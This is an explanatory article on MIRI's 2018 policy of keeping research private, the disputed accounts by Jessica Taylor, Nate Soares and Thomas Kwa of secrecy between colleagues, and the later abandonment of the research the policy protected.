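# Need-to-know secrecy between researchers at MIRI

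## What MIRI announced in 2018 and the reasons it gave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 it announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most of its research results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote that secrecy had also applied between colleagues, who were told not to ask each other what they were working on.

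Secrecy towards outsiders and secrecy between colleagues are different policies, and an institute can adopt either without the other. Keeping one project's information from people on other projects is called compartmentalization. It usually works through a need-to-know rule, under which a person gets a piece of information only if their own work requires it.

The same worry can lead to either policy. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, wrote in its internal infohazard policy that limiting the spread of such information means keeping it from everyone, since each person told could pass it on. That reasoning also applies to colleagues, though Conjecture also weighed its staff's need to coordinate.

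MIRI's researchers worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. They feared that an insight into alignment might also improve capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, might then arrive sooner, before anyone knew how to align it.

### MIRI's research up to 2017

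Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's turn from public outreach to mathematical research to 2013. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015. By then MIRI had published a research agenda, Agent Foundations, about a gap in the standard theories of decision-making. Those theories treat an agent as separate from the world it reasons about, much as a chess player is separate from the board. A real AI system would be part of that world, much smaller than it, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI's mathematicians wanted a theory that covered this case. One of their results was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

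Outsiders had trouble judging the value of MIRI's research even while MIRI was publishing it. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a reviewer called the work technical and abstract, and hard to assess independently because it rarely had local applications. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that its technical advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. It nevertheless thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and aimed to fund about half of MIRI's annual budget.

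### The turn of 2017

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that senior staff, on average, thought an earlier arrival of AGI moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that went in a few months from losing to weak professionals to dominating the best ones, without any large conceptual advance. The staff did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by 2035.

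In the same document, MIRI said it would spend the year on new and very exploratory research directions and would keep that work from the public until at least late 2017. It said that publishing might bring AGI slightly closer, and that secrecy would spare researchers from having to consider whether each new result was safe to release. MIRI added in a footnote that writing for outsiders takes up researchers' time, but that the benefits of writing papers often justify the time. A year and a half later, it counted not having to do this writing as an advantage of secrecy.

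The plan was to reconsider in the autumn, but the secrecy grew. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), which came out a few days after MIRI announced the new policy, dates the increasing habit of not disclosing results to early 2017. The practice was therefore already well over a year old when MIRI gave it a name, and it had begun while Taylor was still on the staff.

The secrecy mainly protected a programme of software research that MIRI later judged a failure. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) told donors that it hoped to hire about ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Soares described the work in the post that announced the policy, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The ideas came from Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein, who had started on a forerunner about three years earlier. The team would build software,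 much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test its intuitions.

The most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimization that could replace gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their numbers in many small steps. Soares wanted the replacement to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and to produce systems that people could understand and align, but he did not expect it to be faster or more efficient. The team also hoped to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Soares gave no technical details and said none would follow soon.

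### The policy and the case for it

MIRI published the post on 22 November 2018. It carries Soares's name, but according to a note, several staff members wrote it and he endorsed all of it, so it is fair to read it as MIRI's position. Under the policy, most results would remain "internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares warned that he was explaining his thinking about the choice, not offering an argument that should convince any rational person in his place.

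Soares's case depends on what he called deconfusion, meaning research that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He gave infinity as an example. At ten, he could ask what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but neither he nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could have made sense of the question. Later mathematicians developed concepts that let an ordinary student make sense of it today. Soares thought the field's ideas about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system were still confused in the same way.

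Soares considered two possibilities: better concepts might also help people build more powerful AI, or they might not. He used interval arithmetic as an example of the second, harmless case. An ordinary square-root operation takes and returns a single number, while the interval version takes and returns a lower and an upper bound. A quantity known to lie between 4 and 9, for example, has a square root between 2 and 3. The method keeps rounding errors within known limits but does not speed up computation. If insights into alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

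Probability theory is an example of the worrying case. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, although an engineer can build a program that recognises cats in pictures while hardly thinking about probability, and could not build one from probability theory alone. Someone deciding in 1800 whether to publish a theorem about probability could not have foreseen these uses. Soares concluded that MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it had, and that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

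Soares admitted that this argument is weaker if AGI is close. If deep learning were already about to produce AGI, new theory from MIRI would have little time to affect capabilities. This is slightly at odds with the history, since MIRI had begun keeping work private just as its staff came to expect AGI sooner. Soares answered that people at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and that he would not commit to a course that was safe only if AGI was near.

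The argument that most surprised some readers was that secrecy could help researchers think more freely. MIRI's researchers knew that their ideas might be useful for advancing AI capabilities, and many of them, including Soares, reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. He feared that the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI had tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared further except after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". People reported thinking more freely there, and their brainstorming ranged more widely.

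Soares called this an empirical observation, but it consisted of researchers' impressions of their own thinking, with no count of ideas and no comparison group. People who enjoy a retreat may well credit secrecy for benefits that came from the quiet. The anxiety was real, though. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering.

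Soares gave less weight to focus as a reason for secrecy. He wrote that early work in a science has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that startup founders report that working in stealth helps them concentrate. Researchers who expect an audience spend effort on how their work will look, and keeping the work private removes that audience.

Soares also doubted that outsiders were losing much. He thought MIRI's current output was at best like Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares added that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. Many other groups were already doing outreach, so he thought MIRI would do more good by working quickly and directly on the research.

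Secrecy also let MIRI decide later which findings to develop and whether to share them with the public, with other closed safety groups or only with organisations strongly committed to security. An idea cannot be made secret again once it is published. Soares acknowledged that waiting gives others less time to build on a result, and that they may waste effort finding it for themselves.

### The costs Soares conceded

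Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, with fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer insights and less criticism from visitors, remote scholars and other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
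- Keeping research private would bring costs of its own, among them social costs and extra logistics.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to make up for part of the loss in recruiting through workshops and internships, and he was not very worried about slowing down other people's research. He expected MIRI to bear the rest in full. He also gave these drawbacks as the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, when it needed outreach and money more. By late 2018, obscurity was less of a problem for MIRI. It reported raising about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total.

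The public debate at the time was also about outsiders. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented the decision as a break with computer science's habit of open publication. Jack Clark, then policy director at the AI company OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others would learn from its consequences. In comments on a link that Bensinger (2018) posted to the forum LessWrong, *On MIRI's new research directions*, Ben Pace called the closure sensible for research but very bad for building up a field. David Manheim, who drew a parallel with biosecurity, agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside. A commenter writing a dissertation on related problems dreaded duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Another pointed out that future recruits learn by reading what MIRI publishes, and suggested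 posting rough scraps of work once they were known to be safe.

### What MIRI said about secrecy among its own staff

In the 2018 post, Soares wrote about results leaving MIRI. He gave no rule about what staff may tell one another, though people sometimes describe the post as announcing silos between MIRI's researchers. MIRI's review of 2018 and its December 2019 fundraiser don't announce internal silos either. The review, published in May 2019, refers to the same policy and adds only that the non-public share of the year's research was larger than expected. The fundraiser (MIRI, 2019) referred readers to the 2018 post for the reasons most of its work was not public. It also described a flat management structure that respected researchers' ability to form their own views of the problem.

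Soares's mention of closed rooms comes closest to describing secrecy between researchers. He wrote that nothing said in them would be shared, but did not say with whom. The surrounding discussion is about the burden of doing research in public, which suggests that he meant outsiders. The promise could equally cover colleagues who were not in the room.

One of the stated benefits counts against need-to-know secrecy between researchers. Before the policy, a researcher with a new idea might worry about its dangers before mentioning it to anyone. Soares wrote that MIRI had gained by moving that assessment from "before internally sharing insights" to "before broadly distributing those insights". Colleagues could hear the idea first and argue about its safety afterwards. But if a researcher must first ask whether a colleague is cleared to hear the idea, the assessment again comes before internal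 sharing, and the researcher's hesitation probably returns too.

The stated policy and a set of compartments are in tension but not strictly incompatible, since a small team could keep some of the benefit by talking freely among its own members. Soares valued the links that kept turning up between lines of research that had looked unrelated. While working mainly on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to an old Agent Foundations problem. Compartments make such discoveries rarer. His list of costs does not mention that loss, unless the "social costs" cover it, probably because the policy he was defending did not divide MIRI's researchers into compartments.

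Yet Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's leaders, had already written in favour of limiting what colleagues share with each other, though for a different kind of organisation. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017, a year before Soares's post, and which became public in May 2022, lists what a trustworthy project to build AGI would need. Two of the six requirements concern secrecy. Research closure is the ability to keep ideas and code within a trusted group, and operational security is the ability to stop others from stealing them.

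Yudkowsky graded performance on each. On closure, a project earns the lowest grade, "token", if its staff accept some secrecy towards outsiders and a researcher can get away with not publishing. It earns "improving" if some of the staff form a closed silo within the project, with leadership's approval. For "adequate", everyone must agree with closure, and colleagues must follow a need-to-know rule: "Information is siloed whenever not everyone on the project needs to know it." A policy that kept results in the building but let everyone inside see them would therefore fall short of "adequate". Adequate operational security would add screening in the style of a government clearance, and guards in a server room with no connection to the outside.

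Yudkowsky's reasons, however, applied to a project that already had an AGI. He imagined a period of at least a year in which the project could not yet align the AGI well enough to use it, but a thief could strip its safeguards and run it at full power. Leaked code would then end in disaster, and even leaked ideas might let someone else build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour. MIRI had no AGI, and Soares wrote that its new optimization methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

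MIRI's staff made the same distinction. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, separated MIRI's own strategy from what it wanted some group in the world to do, and remarked that MIRI "isn't an AGI shop". In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI listed closure and operational security among the needs of a future AGI project, and described its own job separately, as working out which AGI approaches people could align. Yudkowsky's document is therefore good evidence that, in the year MIRI began to close its own research, he thought need-to-know secrecy was right for a project holding dangerous technology. It is weak evidence about whether MIRI's own researchers worked under such a rule, and the people who were there are a better source on that.

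## Jessica Taylor's account of secrecy between colleagues, and the replies

Jessica Taylor came to MIRI after a master's degree at Stanford, co-wrote the logical induction paper, and left in June 2017. She described the institute's internal secrecy in two LessWrong posts, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021) and *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared much of MIRI's social circle. The secrecy she described dates from the first half of 2017, before the announced policy and four years before she wrote the posts.

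Both posts are mostly critical, but Taylor did not regret the job. She had turned down a better-paid offer from Google to take it. In the October post she called the mathematical research fun, at least for a time, and counted logical induction among the best work she had done. In December she added that MIRI had paid her substantially more than a university would have, and that the job had taught her a lot and helped her career. She also wrote that Soares, her boss, had not acted especially badly compared with other people in authority.

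### The no-asking rule

Taylor traced the secrecy to a change in forecasts. At a conference in early 2017, she heard another attendee joke that a "short timelines bug" was going around, because a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, and the institute became very secretive. Many researchers were working on secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. MIRI's own documents support this part of her account well. They give the same date for the start of the secrecy and report the same change in staff expectations.

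Taylor reported that the rule against asking colleagues about their work existed because a question might force someone to reveal that they were on a secret project. Someone with an ordinary project could simply answer, but someone with a secret one would have to lie or decline, and declining would give away that there was a secret. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects instead with an executive, who would connect people whose work was similar. In *Occupational Infohazards* she named the executive as Soares.

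This comes close to a need-to-know system, with Soares judging whose work overlapped enough for them to talk. Taylor's descriptions differ on how strict it was. In October she described a rule against asking what others were working on. In December she wrote that researchers were told "not to talk to each other about research", which would have stopped them discussing even their open projects. The October version is safer to rely on because it fits the reason she reported, which explains a ban on questions but not on conversation, and because when Soares challenged her, she again described a rule against asking.

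### What Soares and a former colleague remembered

Soares replied in a long comment under the December post, after checking that Taylor did not object. He wrote that he was frustrated, and that many of her claims seemed rooted in truth but "weirdly distorted". He also warned that his memory was fallible and that he might not have identified the right conversations.

His main correction was that the policy had been much less top-down than she suggested. As he remembered it, various researchers wanted to do closed research, and the staff then discussed at length how much each project could keep private. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private. The list of participants was harder to settle. Researchers wondered whether naming one project's members would undermine other projects that kept theirs private, presumably because the secrecy would then stand out.

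Soares wanted everyone to get back to work, and he recalled telling a group of researchers to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor then came to him with more questions about what she could ask and whom. He remembered telling her that she should work on what she wanted, as privately or openly as she wanted, and that anyone on a closed project who wanted her help would let her know, perhaps through him. He guessed that Taylor's no-asking rule came from a minor point in one of these conversations, that people should not have to reveal whether they were doing closed research.

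Taylor held to her account. She remembered hearing about the policy from above, at a meeting, even if it was other researchers who had wanted it. She had thought it bad enough to complain about, and said MIRI might have changed it as a result. She accepted that not everyone remembered the rule. She also said that Yudkowsky, in a recent conversation, had not disagreed that it had been the policy at some point, but this is weak confirmation because it is only her report that he did not disagree.

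Taylor and Soares both say that some MIRI researchers could keep the content of their work from colleagues, and perhaps even the fact that they were doing it, and that Soares could put people in touch. Some compartmentalization among researchers in 2017 is therefore close to undisputed. They disagree over whether researchers had a right not to answer or a duty not to ask, and there is little evidence for the duty beyond Taylor's word. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Declining to answer can give the answer away, so people who took the right seriously would have had a reason to discourage the question. Taylor may have heard a prohibition where Soares meant a courtesy, or Soares may have forgotten how firmly someone stated the rule. In either case, Taylor can have worked under it for only about half a year, or less if her complaint succeeded.

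Another former researcher, who left MIRI when Taylor did and for about the same reasons, commented under *Occupational Infohazards* and referred to parts of MIRI's work "behind closed doors I wasn't allowed through", but did not mention a no-asking rule. The commenter recalled that respected colleagues had decided the world was going to end very soon, and had made it extremely difficult for others to check their work. This is the best independent support for Taylor's general account, and it carries more weight because the commenter disputed other things she had written.

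### Secret mathematics and an unpublished forecast

Taylor gave one example of research that MIRI kept secret for a reason other than AI capabilities. The research concerned extortion and precommitment, which means committing in advance to a course of action. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve or crash. According to Taylor, MIRI's leaders were considering mathematical models that generalised this move to agents who precommit and extort each other, and they treated the details as an infohazard.

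Taylor wrote that the harm they expected was mostly unspecified. She linked their caution to Yudkowsky's strong reaction, years before, to Roko's Basilisk, a forum post about a future AI that might threaten people. Soares replied only to passages that cited him personally and did not address this one, so Taylor is the only source for the example. It is also poor evidence of secrecy between colleagues, since she evidently knew what the work was about.

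The pressure not to publish forecasts was also about keeping information from outsiders. In the October post Taylor recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive. The argument was that a real conversation about this among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner. She did similar forecasting work after leaving MIRI and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. She also recalled people putting a good deal of effort into trying to convince her that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, was endangering the world.

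Soares remembered telling Taylor that she was welcome to publicise her own research, with his full support. Their accounts may both be true, since she did not say who had discouraged the forecast, and a researcher can have formal permission to publish while the people around her treat publishing as reckless. Taylor complained that colleagues constantly urged her to consider the harm that publishing might do, but not the good it might do or the harm that concealment might do.

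### "The pieces to make AGI"

*Occupational Infohazards* describes a conversation between Taylor and Soares. As Taylor first told it, Soares said that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already available and that someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself and said she was capable of it.

Taylor, who had studied machine learning and co-written a paper in the field, considered the task completely beyond her. She compared it to a university course in which the final project is a workable AGI design, with no hints from the teacher or the other students. She did not believe Soares had such a design either. She concluded that he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner ring of people who were paid for having it.

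Soares recalled that Taylor had argued AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and that he had replied that nobody could be confident of that without knowing what was missing. He then said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. He wrote that he did not think this particularly likely, and denied having claimed to know what the insights were.

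Soares thought the assignment might have been an exercise he had recommended for years. About every six months, a researcher would open a text file and try to outline a program for a "friendly" AI, one that pursues human values, while ignoring limits on computing power. Nobody was supposed to succeed. Where the researcher got stuck would show what the research still had to explain. Soares recalled that Taylor had suggested this exercise, or something like it, to potential MIRI hires. He guessed that he had used some shorthand for it, perhaps shortly after MIRI switched to nondisclosure by default, and that she had misunderstood. He wrote that he had never believed she could create a workable design, and he apologised for the miscommunication.

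Taylor edited her post to record that Soares had not meant to give the claim a high probability and had not expected either of them to produce a working design. She still defended her reading at the time as reasonable, citing Gricean implicature, the meaning a listener can fairly infer from the fact that a speaker thought a remark worth making. She argued that AI researchers have produced designs that do not work throughout the history of the field, so another failure would have been no evidence that the pieces were already available. If the exercise was meant to support that claim, its aim had to be a design that worked.

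Taylor's reasoning holds only if the remark and the exercise belonged together, and Soares's account suggests that she, or both of them, had confused two separate things. His explanation is more plausible because it requires only a careless phrase and a known exercise, while hers requires a manager to set an impossible task and mean it. But secrecy made the misunderstanding more likely and harder to correct. Taylor could not easily tell whether a manager knew something dangerous or knew nothing and was following a general policy of caution, because the manager would decline to give details in either case.

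### How well the details held up

Other readers also found that Taylor's summaries went further than the events she described. In her opening summary in *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor originally claimed that MIRI already knew of a working AGI design. One commenter compared this with her account of the conversation, which was much weaker, and she reworded the summary to say only that the conversation had implied it. A MIRI employee who had not overlapped with her there complained that she mixed what she had observed with what she had inferred, and stated both too confidently.

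Taylor also wrote that when she suggested persuading staff at DeepMind, Google's AI company, to care about alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares called this naive and told her it was reasonable for MIRI to develop precursors to AGI in-house and compete. If so, MIRI was closer than its public statements suggested to the kind of AGI project for which Yudkowsky had recommended need-to-know rules. Soares denied the substance of her account. He did not expect the leading companies to stop in time, but he favoured talking to them, and thought they would respond better to a solution to alignment than to requests to stop.

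Yudkowsky did not remember making the remark and thought it did not sound like him. Taylor then said it was made at a research retreat, where several people were talking on couches. Yudkowsky agreed that something like that could have happened, but said that a nuanced group discussion was very different from what her post had suggested.

Taylor had also written that Soares was unhappy about a friend of hers, a critic of MIRI, talking to "his" employees. Soares remembered raising such a concern about somebody else and was confident that he had never forbidden anyone to talk to anyone. He allowed that he may have said he did not expect her conversations with the friend to be productive. Taylor corrected the post and explained that she had heard the story second-hand.

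Taylor said that friends had helped to edit the post, and that she had included some of their text without checking it as rigorously as her own. She said she could not have written the one-paragraph overall summary herself. She also said that she wanted to protect her friend from blame, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer. These admissions are a reason to trust her honesty and to rely more on her descriptions of particular events than on her summaries.

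Soares fully accepted one of her criticisms. In 2017 she had objected to a MIRI blog post that expressed excitement about OpenAI, then a new organisation. Soares had insisted at the time that this was not a lie, since "excited" could describe how strong a feeling was without implying that it was good. In his reply he called it a mistake to have published official posts that were less than fully candid, and credited Taylor with pointing this out early.

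### The effects Taylor described

Taylor thought secrecy had slowed MIRI down. In her December post, she wrote that MIRI prioritized secrecy over researching at a decent pace, and that this was a losing strategy for anyone who wanted safety research to advance faster than capabilities. She gave no measure of the pace before and after the secrecy began, and she could not have known how the closed projects were going.

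She also believed that the policies taught researchers to distrust themselves and each other. She reasoned that whether information does good or harm depends on the motives of the people who have it, so an institute that generally withholds information from its own researchers seems to suspect their motives. She began to wonder whether her own were bad. A commenter objected that MIRI could have had reasons for the policy unrelated to anyone's motives. That is true, and Soares gave one such reason when he said that project leaders had asked for privacy. But the objection does not count against Taylor's report of how it felt to work under the policy.

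Taylor's third complaint was that neither employees nor donors could check MIRI's extraordinary claims about its own importance, and that secrecy also hid the evidence for whether secrecy was necessary. The former colleague's remark about work that was hard to check supports the first part, at least for employees. In the October post, Taylor added that the restrictions were hard to discuss because they covered discussion of MIRI itself. When she later tried to recall MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in connection with all this, her best example was a referral to Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, to learn how to keep secrets psychologically. She did not take up the referral.

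### The dispute over her breakdown

Taylor had a psychotic episode in the autumn of 2017, three to four months after leaving MIRI, and wrote that the institute's information security policies had contributed to it. She said her work had involved thinking about futures in which AI caused suffering on an enormous scale. Soares recalled mentioning such futures only rarely and in passing. In *Occupational Infohazards* she argued that the main problem was having frightening ideas and being unable to talk about them most of the time, rather than the ideas alone. During the episode she was extremely distressed by the thought that everyone was taking part in a cover-up.

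Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, had commented on the October post with a different explanation for Taylor's breakdown. He attributed it to a circle of friends around a former head of MIRI, which he said encouraged distrust of institutions and the use of psychedelic drugs. He acknowledged that he did not have hard evidence for all of this. Readers largely took his side. Taylor reported that her post had stood above 200 points on LessWrong before his comment, and that by December it had fallen to 61 while his comment had reached 382. Alexander later spoke to the former head, who disagreed with his account, and added a note that the man might not have been central to the group.

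Taylor's December post was partly a reply. She agreed that psychedelics had played a part, along with several nights without sleep, but said she had started taking them before she talked much with this friend. She also said she had noticed problems at MIRI before he discussed them with her, and that talking about them had been a relief. Her "highly-uncertain guess" was that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to the episode than he had, though she thought the structure of the situation mattered so much that dividing the causes among individuals made little sense.

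Alexander replied that he disagreed with many of her interpretations but generally accepted her facts about the circle of friends. He now agreed that the friend's ideas and the drugs were not the only cause, though they might have contributed. He also said he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI, so his explanation was not evidence about how secrecy worked there.

The colleague who had left MIRI at the same time proposed four causes: the burden of feeling responsible for the far future, the paranoid local politics of 2017, psychedelics, and a predisposition. The colleague thought that none would have been enough alone and that the content of MIRI's research was a red herring. Taylor agreed that the four made up the vast majority of the explanation, although she questioned what a predisposition meant. Secrecy was relevant to the local politics, which in the colleague's account included the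 stress of being unable to check the claims of alarmed colleagues.

One person's history can't show how much each of these contributed, because they overlapped and Taylor's episode began after she had left the institute. Taylor described the strain she felt under the secrecy, and her colleague described a similar strain, but neither could observe what would have happened without it. Taylor told a commenter that her main claim was not that MIRI was especially likely to cause psychosis.

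## What happened to MIRI's research and researchers under the policy

### Who the policy covered

The policy restricted some of MIRI's researchers much more than others. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, announced on arrival that his research would stay public by default. MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. Hubinger wanted to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and other institutions, and he thought this required sharing results. He promised to review his work for possible harm before publishing it.

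A commenter who defended the policy replied that such cases needed little bureaucracy, and that work should be public if everyone on the research programme thought it obviously should be. This rule is looser than the one MIRI announced, because it leaves the decision to the people who did the work. It was one person's reading of the policy, but Hubinger's exemption fits it. The commenter also expected researchers who felt uneasy about publishing to benefit a good deal from secrecy, and warned that people in machine learning, where the incentives favour publication, are too quick to call their own work safe.

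Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whom MIRI funded, said the policy had no direct effect on her. She used her own judgement about what to publish both before and after it. She made the vast majority of her work public, because she dropped any line of research she thought would increase the danger. She mostly held back early ideas that she never developed.

Others did mostly closed work but could say so. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris told readers of a public forum that his technical work was mostly on nondisclosed-by-default research. Soares recalls that in 2017 people were not supposed to have to reveal even that much. Because Shlegeris volunteered the information, his answer does not show whether colleagues were free to ask for it.

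No former employee appears to have published a first-hand account of a no-asking rule after 2018. One of the longer public complaints about MIRI from this period, *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), is by Viktoriya, a programmer who never worked there. She describes waiting for a reply that never came during the hiring process, and questions how far applicants could trust what MIRI told them.

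*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) contains second-hand reports of complaints like Taylor's. In this dialogue, two LessWrong users interview Kwa, who had just finished a year at MIRI. Bird Concept had heard past employees complain, in effect, that they could not think clearly about a problem when they could see only part of it, and Kwa had heard similar complaints. Neither said who had complained or when, so the complaints could date from 2017 or from the years after the announcement. They make it more likely that some compartmentalization outlasted Taylor's time at MIRI, but they don't show how much.

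### Thomas Kwa's year with Soares

Kwa's experience is better evidence because it is first-hand and clearly dates from after 2018. He worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time for the first six months, on a small team that started as him, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. Soares mentored them about four hours a day, one week in every six. They set out to study what Soares called the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's capabilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. The project gradually became an attempt to understand goal-directed thinking in general.

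Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were close to insights about capabilities. As Kwa described it, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The team had set out to study the sharp left turn, but when the project ended, Kwa had still not heard some of Soares's explanations for it.

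Soares kept back ideas that the team needed for its own work, which is stricter than a need-to-know rule. He weighed the danger of each disclosure against the team's chance of using it well, and an inexperienced team is less likely to do so. Kwa was not sure that full access would have made the project succeed, but he thought it would have improved the odds.

Kwa's case also differs from the complaints he had heard from former employees. The team members had to work out their own approach to the problem; management had not given them one piece of a larger design. They could talk freely with each other inside a single "info bubble". They needed Soares's approval to share information from him outside the bubble, but could share their own ideas as they saw fit.

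The team found this hard to apply. Its whole purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea a member had was partly his. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long discussion of which of Soares's ideas it drew on, and which earlier ideas those came from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. Even in the dialogue, Kwa left some things vague because he was unsure what Soares would want public.

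Soares remembered the terms differently. In a comment under the dialogue, he wrote that he had made the agreement with Hebbar, and that the team's privacy obligations were to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares. He said he had tried several times to tell the whole team this, perhaps without success. Kwa had added that Soares demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases, and that in practice the team preferred to ask him.

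Taylor and Soares had disagreed in much the same way about 2017. Both times, a researcher worked under a stricter rule than the one Soares believed he had set. Two cases are not many, but people who are unsure of a secrecy rule will tend to follow the strictest version they can imagine, because leaking something dangerous is irreversible and an overly strict guess loses only some useful conversations.

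### The fear behind the caution, in numbers

The team feared spreading a way of thinking more than leaking a particular result. Kwa explained that Soares and Yudkowsky were thought to have a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up progress there. Kwa concluded that the team had lacked enough evidence for this belief and should have shared more.

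When a reader called the belief extraordinary, Kwa gave rough estimates. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading when the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. The chance that it was useful and would spread was therefore about 2% if the team was careful and 7.5% if they talked to many people. He had once been more confident in some of the methods and would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which raises those figures to about 7% and 22.5%.

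The benefit of secrecy is the difference between the estimated danger when researchers talk freely and when they are careful. Kwa's earlier estimates imply that caution lowered the danger by about sixteen percentage points, and his later ones by about five. These figures, which he stressed were all very rough, don't measure how much harm the spread of the ideas would do. They do show that he changed his mind mainly because he lost confidence in the ideas. A team has much stronger reason to keep quiet if it thinks its methods are probably powerful than if it has been stuck for a year.

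These numbers are also a reason a weak team might be told to say little. Kwa had worried that the team had a low chance of a big success, while sharing its ideas would carry a fixed chance of helping capabilities whether or not the team succeeded. On those assumptions, the project could easily do more harm than good. Soares added that he thought it possible he had ideas that could speed up capabilities, which is very different from being confident that any particular one worked, and he pointed out that most ideas do not.

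However, Kwa could name a specific loss. Near the end, the team talked to Shlegeris, who pointed out enough problems with the research that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. This is the clearest case of the policy wasting a researcher's time, although Kwa did not say that anyone had forbidden the conversation.

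His colleagues were less critical of the secrecy. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, found the rules basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought communication problems with Soares had roughly halved the team's speed. Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

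Much of the project's trouble had little to do with secrecy. Kwa complained about the long gaps between meetings, Soares's unusual analogies, and his visible distress at disagreement, which made people disagree less. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Soares recalled being reluctant to give the project much personal attention and agreeing to occasional mentoring only because Hebbar proposed it.

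### The end of the 2017 programme

By the time Kwa arrived, MIRI had lost faith in the research that the policy had mainly protected. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. In its next annual update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

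Soares did not know why the research had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The work stopped partly because he felt the team was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. The slow pace counts somewhat against the 2018 case for secrecy, in which freer and faster thinking was one of the main attractions, but secrecy may still have helped, since the work could have been even slower in public.

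In the update, MIRI also described its other research, most of which was nondisclosed too. It warned that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole, and named two pieces of public work as the year's most interesting.

The first was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The usual model assumes an agent and an environment that persist over time and exchange information through a fixed channel. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation, so the same situation can contain different agents, or agents made of smaller ones.

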